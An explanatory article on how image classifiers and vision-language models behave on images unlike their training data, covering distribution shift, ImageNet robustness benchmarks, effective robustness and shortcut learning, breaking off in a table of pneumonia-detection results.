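# How image classifiers and other learned systems handle cases absent from their training data

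## What does an image classifier learn, and when is an image outside its training data?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "school bus". Engineers collect pictures that people have already labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with those labels, rather than a programmer writing rules for it to follow. Phones use classifiers to sort photo albums, and cars use similar software to find pedestrians. Sooner or later a classifier receives a picture unlike any in the collection, and its answer then depends a good deal on how it turns pixels into a label.

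### From pixels to a label

A colour photo is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes them through many layers of arithmetic, each combining the outputs of the one before, and produces a much shorter list called the embedding, typically of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training tends to give similar images similar embeddings. Two photos of tabby cats may share almost no pixel values and still have embeddings that are close together.

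For each label, the network stores a list of weights as long as the embedding. In the last step, it multiplies each weight by the matching entry in the embedding and adds up the products to get the label's score. Engineers choose the fixed list of possible labels, called the label set, before training starts.

A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares of a total of 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

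$$\text{share of label } j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a photo scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each of these by their sum, 11.11, gives the softmax scores, about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which people often read as the classifier's confidence.

If the same classifier is given a photo of an aeroplane, the shares must still add up to 1, and they can only be divided among cat, dog and car. Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because only the differences between them matter. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 might suggest that nothing fits, but they produce the same shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A high softmax score therefore means only that one label scored much higher than the others on the list. Because softmax alone cannot answer "none of these", researchers have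 developed separate methods for flagging unfamiliar images.

Training sets the network's weights. MIT's textbook chapter *Introduction to Learning* describes the usual method, which gives each labelled image a penalty (the cross-entropy loss) equal to minus the logarithm of the share the network assigned to the correct label. The penalty for the photo above is 0.41 if it really shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a car. The procedure works out which small change to each weight would lower the average penalty over the training images, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average includes only the training images, so the network's behaviour on any other picture is a by-product of fitting them.

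### Training sets, test sets and the assumption that joins them

ImageNet is the standard collection for research on this subject. According to Luccioni in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, it dates from 2009, and its makers scraped pictures from the web and had workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, check them. The most common of its several versions has 1,000 labels and 1.28 million training images.

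A low penalty on the training images is weak evidence that a network will classify new images well, because a large network can simply memorise the training labels. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) reports that standard training methods reach over 90% accuracy on ImageNet's training images even after all the labels have been replaced with random ones. A network can only do this by memorising the labels of individual images. Researchers therefore report accuracy on a test set, a separate collection of images that they don't use to set the weights.

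Accuracy on a test set says something about future pictures only under an assumption. Write x for an image and y for its correct label, and let P(x, y) be the probability that a random draw from some population of labelled images yields that pair. The population from which the training examples in effect came is the training distribution. Classical learning theory assumes that the test examples, and the examples in later use, come from the same one:

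$$P_{\text{test}}(x, y) = P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$$

Where this holds, accuracy on the test set is a good estimate of accuracy on the population the images were drawn from. With 50,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 76% will lie within about 0.4 percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. That margin of error does not apply to images from any other population, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) states the assumption and then notes that it rarely holds in practice. It may not hold even within ImageNet, where *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) found differences between the training images and the evaluation images.

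An image is out-of-distribution if it is very unlikely under the training distribution, and in-distribution otherwise, though there is no sharp line between the two. Distribution shift is any difference between the whole collection of data a model was trained on and the collection it is used on, so a shift can be large even if no individual image looks odd.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The probability P(x, y) equals both P(x) × P(y given x) and P(y) × P(x given y). Most of the standard terms for distribution shift name the factor that changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, covers the first three kinds below and is the source of the cartoon and soft-drink examples.

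| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the images that turn up | P(y given x) | Photos of cats and dogs in training, cartoons of them in use |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each label is | P(x given y) | Equal numbers of cats and dogs in training, nine dogs to every cat in use |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the right label for a given image | P(x) | The same photo of a soft drink is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another |
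| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups within the data | The images within each group | Waterbirds mostly over water in training, often over land in use |
| New classes | The kinds of thing that turn up | The label set | An aeroplane, for a classifier of cats, dogs and cars |

Label shift causes errors on ambiguous images. Suppose a blurred photo has a 0.6 probability of showing a cat when cats and dogs are equally common. Where dogs outnumber cats nine to one, the odds that it shows a cat are divided by nine, and the probability falls to about 0.14. A classifier trained on the balanced collection still assigns 0.6 and answers "cat". Dive into Deep Learning notes that any classifier trained on 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each faces label shift on release, because people photograph some categories far more often than others.

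Average accuracy can hide a classifier's weakness to subpopulation shift. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the training data as a weighted mixture of groups and defines the shift as a change in the weights. One of its test cases is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds, which makes four groups. The largest group has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest has 56. A classifier that got every image in the smallest group wrong and all the others right would score 98.8% on that mixture, but 75% on one that weighted the four groups equally.

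Concept shift is the hardest kind of distribution shift to notice, because the images themselves need not change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap meanings overnight. No inspection of unlabelled images could reveal the swap. According to the textbook, learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how new data relate to old. Every remedy for distribution shift therefore depends on an assumption about which parts of P(x, y) will stay the same.

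The names for these kinds of shift are not fully settled. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses "concept/semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls that "semantic shift" and distinguishes it from other kinds of shift. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, *distribution shift*, use a change from 50% dogs to 90% dogs as an example of subpopulation shift, though it fits the definition of label shift just as well. Some of this reflects a real overlap, since a label is one way of dividing images into groups. Real data also tend to combine different kinds of shift, as Waterbirds does according to Yang and colleagues.

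### Why rare cases escape any dataset

Collecting more pictures cannot make a training set complete. In *Is My Dataset Biased?*, an invited conference talk, Saenko argues that a finite dataset cannot include every variation in the world, so every dataset is biased in some way. In Saenko's example, a detector trained on people on the pavement could fail on jaywalkers.

Feldman's paper, which treats each class as a mixture of many kinds, allows a rough estimate of how much a training set misses. The class "bird", for example, covers numerous species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Feldman's worked case has 50,000 kinds, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. If someone draws 50,000 examples at random, about 17% of them are the only one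 of their kind. Further arithmetic on the same case shows that roughly 37,000 of the 50,000 kinds never appear in the sample. Each is very rare, but together they are common enough that the next picture has about a 17% chance of belonging to one of them. Doubling the number of examples lowers that chance only to about 12%.

That 17% is not an error rate, because a network may well get an unseen kind right if it resembles a familiar one. Feldman's argument applies to the kinds that the network cannot get right this way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this line of theory, cautions that it is unclear how far such idealised settings carry over to more typical datasets. But the real world is worse than the model in one respect, because it has no fixed list of 50,000 kinds.

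Large driving datasets also contain few rare cases. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 widely used driving datasets into a collection of about a million items, in which police officers, ships and geese, for example, hardly occurred, and still found too few rare scenes for its purposes. *M4World* (2026) describes collecting thousands of hours of driving a day. This steadily improves performance on common cases, but the models still struggle with rare ones, such as a truck hauling trees. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) calls rare events the central open challenge of the field.

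### Classifying with labels given in words

The classifiers described so far can only use the labels they were trained with. To add "aeroplane", someone has to collect labelled images of aeroplanes and train the classifier again. CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, can use new labels without this step. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP was an early large example of a vision-language model, one trained on images together with text.

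CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. They are trained together on batches of 32,768 image–text pairs. Each image in a batch is compared with each text by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. This gives over a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. Softmax then turns each image's similarities to all the texts into shares that add up to 1, and does the same for each text's similarities to all the images. Training adjusts both networks to raise the shares of the true pairs. Radford and colleagues had first tried training a network to predict the caption word by word, but found that learning to pick out the right caption from a batch was far more efficient.

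To classify an image with CLIP, a user puts each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP computes the embedding of each sentence and of the image, and softmax converts the similarities between them into shares, one for each label. This is called zero-shot classification because the user provides no training examples for the task. The text embeddings serve as the final layer's weights, which an ordinary classifier would have stored. On ImageNet, the best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy, matching ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images. The best earlier zero-shot result was 11.5%.

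The wording used to describe each class affects CLIP's accuracy. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the bird, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Averaging over 80 sentence templates instead of using one raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. CLIP did badly on some specialised tasks, including counting objects and recognising German traffic signs.

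"Zero-shot" means that CLIP had no training examples prepared for the task, though its 400 million web images surely included many pictures of dogs. If the user types only "cat", "dog" and "car", the aeroplane's shares still go to those three labels, but adding a fourth now takes a few seconds.

### Answering in free text

Another family of vision-language models works without the list. According to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), many of the open ones take the trained image network from CLIP and add a connector, a small trained component that converts its output into a form a language model can process alongside text. The language model then writes its answer one fragment at a time. It still uses softmax, but now to distribute probability among possible next fragments of text, so the answer to "What type of object is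 in this image?" can be "an aeroplane", a sentence, or a statement that the picture is unclear.

This freedom makes the answers harder to mark. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) tested 13 such models on ten datasets. They had to decide how to mark answers such as "sofa" when the official label was "couch", or "dog" when it was "pug". On the datasets of everyday objects and places, one model scored 46% when its answer had to contain the exact label, and 79% when a second language model judged whether the answer fitted.

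Giving the model a list of permitted answers only partly solves this. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put all 1,000 ImageNet labels into the prompt, but the models sometimes replied with a label that was not on the list. Mapping each such answer to the nearest permitted one raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 75.4% to 76.4%. The best conventional classifier in the comparison scored 90.1%. The researchers then relabelled the 31,250 test images they were using, and found that about 38% showed objects from more than one class and about 4% showed nothing on the list. Under the new labels, which accept any correct answer, GPT-4o rose to 82.4% while the conventional classifier stayed at 90.0%.

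## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on images unlike their training images?

A standard network trained on all of ImageNet correctly classifies about 77% of that dataset's test images, about 65% of new photos that researchers gathered by the same procedure, and only about a quarter of sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers measure these losses with test sets that change the images but keep all or part of ImageNet's label set, so they can run an existing classifier without retraining it.

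### How the test sets differ from ImageNet

The mildest test uses new images collected in the same way as the originals. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) returned to Flickr, took pictures uploaded in a similar period, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Their test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images. Any loss of accuracy on it must come from details of the procedure that the researchers tried but failed to hold constant.

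*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the ObjectNet dataset as 50,000 real photos of objects with unusual poses, camera angles and backgrounds. Tests of ImageNet classifiers use only the 113 of its 313 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test photos altered by software, which adds noise, blur, fog, snow or compression errors without changing what the photos show. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that there are 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered copies of the whole test set.

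Two other sets use images that don't look like photographs. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of 200 classes. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) says they include art, cartoons, origami, toys and video game graphics. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes. According to *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), the sketches remove most of the colour and texture but preserve the object's shape.

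To build ImageNet-A, researchers downloaded a large number of labelled photos from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and elsewhere, and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*). People then selected the clear photos of a single object, leaving 7,500 images from 200 classes. The dataset can be used to test whether a model correctly classifies photos that an earlier one got wrong, but not to measure how often such photos occur.

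In WILDS, a group of datasets from practical applications, nobody had to invent the shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used three of them:

- iWildCam contains animal photos from camera traps, automatic cameras left outdoors. The test photos come from cameras that supplied no training images, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.
- FMoW contains satellite images, from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing. The score is the accuracy in whichever region of the world the model does worst.
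- Camelyon17 contains patches of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the task is to say whether a patch includes tumour. The test patches come from a hospital absent from the training data, where staff stain and scan tissue differently.

### The size of the losses

The models that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNet-V2, their new test set, lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss was equivalent to roughly five years of progress in the field.

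Recent figures for a standard network look much the same. In *Fast and Useful*, a study of computer-generated training images, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on real photos for comparison. They trained one group on 1.28 million images covering all 1,000 classes, and the other on 100 classes with 500 images each.

| Test images | 1,000-class network | 100-class network |
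|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 65.2% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.4% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 25.4% (200 classes) | 30.8% (19 classes) |
| ImageNet-A | 2.5% (200 classes) | 4.3% (15 classes) |

The V2 and Sketch rows can be compared directly with the first row because they cover all of each network's classes. Accuracy falls by about 11 points on V2 and more than 50 on Sketch. The last two rows are harder to compare with it because they cover only some of the classes, very few for the smaller network, while the networks could still assign any label they had learned. Many evaluations of ImageNet-A allow only its 200 labels, which makes the task easier.

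The ImageNet-A scores are also low partly because of how the dataset was built. It excludes every photo that one ResNet-50 classified correctly, so another ResNet-50 was bound to do badly. Taori and colleagues found that models score close to chance on ImageNet-A until their accuracy on ordinary images reaches ResNet-50's, and that scores rise steeply beyond that point.

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so these numbers don't show how well the best current systems perform. Models trained on much larger datasets, such as CLIP, lose far less accuracy on several of these test sets.

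### Are the labels wrong, or the images harder?

Some of the measured loss could also come from mislabeled test images, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as its test set. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, but the new labels raised the accuracy of conventionally trained classifiers by at most 1.2%.

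Wrong labels could explain a loss only if the new test set had many more of them than the old one. ImageNet-C can't have more, since it reuses ImageNet's photos and labels. ImageNet-A might, because its makers chose images that classifiers got wrong. Guo (2026) checked this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* by having an annotator relabel a sample without seeing the official labels. About 10% of the official labels were wrong (95% interval 5% to 16%), compared with 11.1% for ImageNet itself by Guo's count. A perfect classifier marked wrong on every mislabelled image would still score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

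The objection is much stronger for images that every model gets wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and found 1,892 that none of them classified correctly. Of those with a clear relabelling result, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. On ImageNet-V2, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled. A benchmark made only of such images would therefore consist mostly of mislabelled images, unless people checked them afterwards, as they did for ImageNet-A.

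ImageNet-V2 raises the other half of the objection, that the new images are simply harder. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss:

- Bad luck in the draw is too small an effect. With 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way.
- Years of tuning models against the same test images might have inflated the original scores. In that case the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones.
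- The remaining explanation is difficulty. When the researchers kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models almost regained their original accuracy.

The V2 images are harder for classifiers but do not seem to be harder for people, who score about the same on both sets according to Taori and colleagues. The same paper notes that a substantial drop also remained on ObjectNet after another researcher had allowed for doubtful labels. The objection that V2 is more difficult is therefore correct, but it is a weak defense of the classifiers. Their accuracy changed by more than ten points because of a choice about which photos to keep, and that choice had little effect on people's accuracy.

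### The relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy

The losses on ImageNet-V2 follow a simple pattern. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits nearly all their models, with both accuracies in per cent:

$$\text{accuracy on V2} = 1.11 \times \text{ordinary accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponds to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. This linear trend still holds for the 1,000-class network that Bartkowiak and colleagues trained seven years later. Based on the network's 76.7% accuracy on the old test set, the trend predicts 64.9% on the new one, and the measured accuracy was 65.2%.

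Existing theory gave no reason to expect this pattern. The usual bounds only limit the difference between the two accuracies, based on some measure of the distance between the two distributions. Within that limit, models with equal ordinary accuracy could have almost any accuracy on the unfamiliar images. Miller and colleagues therefore tested how widely the pattern holds on more than 3,000 trained models. These included neural networks of many designs and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images.

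They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces each percentage with the matching number of standard deviations from the center of a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. This stretches the top of the range, where each further point is harder to gain. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of tiny images in ten classes.

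| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after training on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In detailed tests on CIFAR-10, training for longer, using more images from the same source or changing a model's size moved the model along the line relating accuracy on familiar kinds of images to accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but not off it. The line is therefore a useful baseline for judging new training methods. A method may raise accuracy on sketches just because it produces a better classifier overall, and researchers who ignore the baseline will mistake this for a special resistance to shift.

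Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate the two. For a model f, let acc₁ be its ordinary accuracy, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted images, and β(x) the shifted accuracy that the line gives for standard models with ordinary accuracy x. Then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose model A scores 70% on ordinary images and 62% on V2. The V2 line above predicts 57.5%, so A's effective robustness is +4.5 points. Model B scores 80% and 67%. It is more accurate than A on both sets, but the line predicts 68.6%, so its effective robustness is −1.6 points. B is still the better choice for classifying photos like these. Researchers use effective robustness to test whether a method has changed the relation between the two accuracies, and a poor classifier can have a high value.

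Taori and colleagues found that models with positive effective robustness can still be less accurate than ordinary models on the same unfamiliar images. They tested models that had been through adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations calculated to cause errors. The test used groups of near-identical video frames and counted only a model's worst frame in each group. The models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s.

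The study tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method meant to increase robustness. On unaltered photos, most of these methods gave no effective robustness, and robustness to artificial corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, which gained a point or two. More data did not always help, since one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the accuracy predicted from its standard test score.

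### Where the relation weakens or reverses

The pattern fails badly on the tissue images of Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on their training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. A model's ordinary test score would therefore be almost useless for predicting its accuracy on a new hospital's slides. The pattern was also weak for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, especially random (Gaussian) noise.

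One method ranks models without labelled images from the new setting, using how often pairs of models give the same answer. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these rankings with the models' true order, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, where models' accuracies on the original and new images fall almost exactly on a line, and 0.973 on ObjectNet. It fell to 0.197 on ImageNet-A and −0.637 on Camelyon17, a set of medical images. The method tended to prefer the worse models on Camelyon17, where a warning would be most useful.

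Accuracy on shifted images can even fall as ordinary accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this effect by combining wrong labels in the training data with nuisance features, which are features of the image unrelated to the correct answer.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to sort handwritten digits into those below five and the rest. They gave each digit a colour that partly predicted its label, then flipped some of the training labels at random. They trained the networks until they fitted every training label, including the false ones, and tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less informative. Networks that did better on the training distribution also did better on these test digits when few training labels were false, but did worse on them when many were.

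The second experiment used more than 400 networks and FMoW satellite images, selected so that the region of the world partly predicted the label. With correct labels, the relation was positive. It was negative when the labels had noise at a rate of 0.5 and the networks had memorised all of it. If training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise, the relation stayed positive but was weaker. Without false labels, a misleading cue such as colour or region (a shortcut) did not reverse the relation.

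The relevant features of a mislabelled training image point to the correct label, so a network can fit the false label only by giving weight to irrelevant details of that image. These weights are small and do little harm on ordinary test images, but their effects can add up to an error when a shift changes many of those details at once.

Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and answer according to whether the total is positive or negative. Consider a simple case in which n nuisance features each have a weight of 1. The shift pushes each one towards the wrong answer by γ on average, with random variation of standard deviation σ, and no correct total is higher than C. As long as C is no more than nγ, the chance that the shift turns a correct positive answer into an error is at least

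$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n\,(\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 10, this is 71% for 40 nuisance features and 99.6% for 80. A larger training set with the same share of false labels does not help, because it contains more false labels to memorise. In the researchers' simulations, adding such data raised accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on shifted data.

It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The satellite experiment had far more label noise than ImageNet, and the researchers deliberately linked region to label. Miller and colleagues suspected that the scatter on Camelyon17 came from, among other things, the close similarity of images from the same slide or hospital, and they did not attribute it to label noise.

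### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

A model that matches people's accuracy on difficult images might still fail on different images than people do. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, examined this using existing data from people and models that had sorted distorted photos into 16 categories. The data covered 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with distortions including blurring, reduced contrast and added noise. Four people sorted photos for each combination.

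People have no training set that could define "out-of-distribution" for them, so the researchers ranked the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. They left out the most extreme group, in which people were only guessing, and compared errors in two ways. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images. If each gets 20 out of 100 wrong, they will share about four failures by chance, and all 20 if they find exactly the same images hard. Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers give the same wrong answer on images they both got wrong.

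Equally accurate models made different mistakes. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, were often at least as accurate as the other models, but on mildly distorted photos their errors were the least like people's. Convolutional networks, the older family that includes ResNet-50 and builds up its answer from small neighbouring areas, made errors more like people's on those photos. On strongly distorted photos the order was reversed, and with heavy blur or noise the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

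Vision-language models such as CLIP had the most consistently human-like errors. The researchers conjecture that training with text may teach these models which things people tend to confuse, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from those of other differences in training. When images were mildly distorted, several models came close to people in their choice of wrong answer. Overall, however, no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's, including in which photos they misread.

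## Why do classifiers learn cues that fail on new images?

Photos of cows usually show grass. A classifier that labels an image "cow" whenever it detects pasture will be right most of the time, both on its training images and on a test set from the same source, but it will miss a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give this example in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They submitted photos of cows to a commercial labelling service, which returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows in a pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal.

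A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks come from relying on shortcuts.

### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on new photos from the same source. It scores 50% on photos where each animal appears equally often on both backgrounds, and 0% on photos of cows on sand. A classifier that recognised the animals would score 100% in all three cases, but training does not necessarily produce one.

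The training procedure has no information about which cue people had in mind. It gives weight to anything that lowers the average penalty, and some cues are much easier to extract than others. The ground fills much of the picture, and detecting its colour takes little computation. An animal's shape changes with its pose and the camera angle, so a network needs many layers to recognise it. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that the usual training procedure favours simple functions, so the network tends to learn the background first.

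Learning the background also weakens the pressure to learn anything else. Under the usual cross-entropy penalty, an untrained classifier that gives each animal a share of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. One that uses only the background does best by giving 0.95 to the animal that usually goes with it, and its average penalty is

$$0.95 \times (-\ln 0.95) + 0.05 \times (-\ln 0.05) \approx 0.20$$

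The background alone has removed about 70% of the penalty. Under this penalty, each image pushes on the weights with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network gives its correct label. At the start, this strength is 0.5 for every image. Once the network has learned the background, it falls to 0.05 for 95% of the images and rises to 0.95 for the other 5%, for an average of 0.095. A feature that encodes the animal's shape now gets less than a fifth of the push it would have had at the start.

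Three quarters of the remaining penalty comes from the exceptions, the cows on sand and the camels on grass. The network can remove this penalty by learning to tell the animals apart, but it can also memorise those photos, since large networks can fit even random labels. If it memorises them, the penalty falls close to zero, leaving almost no error for training to correct.

Something similar happens in animals. Geirhos and colleagues mention the blocking effect, in which an animal that has associated a light flash with food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well.

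### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset with the same proportions as the cow example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of the water birds were over water and 95% of the land birds were over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. They trained ResNet-50 networks and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classified least accurately.

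| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst group, new images | Worst group, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only (calculated) | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| After 1 pass through the training set | 93.8% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| After 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training set. After one pass, the network scored almost exactly what the background alone would give, as expected if it learns the easy cue first. After 300 passes, it had fitted every training image, including all 56 water birds on land. It had evidently learned a good deal about birds by then, but it still got 40% of new images in its worst group wrong. It had therefore probably fitted some of the exceptions using details that new photos didn't share.

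Waterbirds is artificial, and its makers chose the shortcut, but they found the same pattern in unedited photos of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the training set had few blond men. The network had an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

### When the test set cannot tell two rules apart

In the cow example, a classifier that recognised the animals would at least score higher on an ordinary test set. In other cases, a classifier that relies on an unintended cue scores just as well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules get every training image and ordinary test image right: one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The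 network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. The training data and test score don't determine which of several rules a model has learned, and models that score equally well on the test set perform differently in use. For example, Sagawa and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s on the same Waterbirds images, both with a strong penalty on large weights. The only difference was that the first minimised its average loss and the second minimised the loss on its worst group. The first reached 95.7% accuracy on average but 21.3% on its worst group, while the second reached 96.6% and 84.6%. The Camelyon17 models also performed equally well at their training hospitals but differently at a new one.

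Choosing the model with the best ordinary test score therefore does not guard against cues that fail on new images. To find out which rule a model uses, someone has to suspect a particular cue and collect images in which that cue points to the wrong answer.

### Camera traps

Beery and colleagues used camera traps to test how well a network recognizes animals in new places. Each camera stays in one place, so its photos share a background, and no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset had 57,868 photos of 15 kinds of animal, taken by 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained the network on photos from ten of the cameras, then tested it on photos from the same cameras on other days and on photos from nine new cameras.

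The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers cropped each photo to the animal before training and testing, the error rates fell by more than half, to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones.

Cropping removes most of the scenery, so memorised backgrounds cannot fully explain why classifiers fail at new locations. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from place to place, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the failures occur than that any one shortcut causes them.

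Biologists face the same practical problem either way. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed using a general detector to find the animals and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled local photos. The problem has persisted, and *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 photos, along with a set from the Serengeti, to study how recognition carries over from one region to another.

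### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The evidence for a specific shortcut is stronger in medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained a network on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays combined.

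The researchers measured the network's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Ranking method | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Network | NIH only | 0.733 |
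| Network | Indiana | 0.815 |
| Hospital name alone | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.861 |

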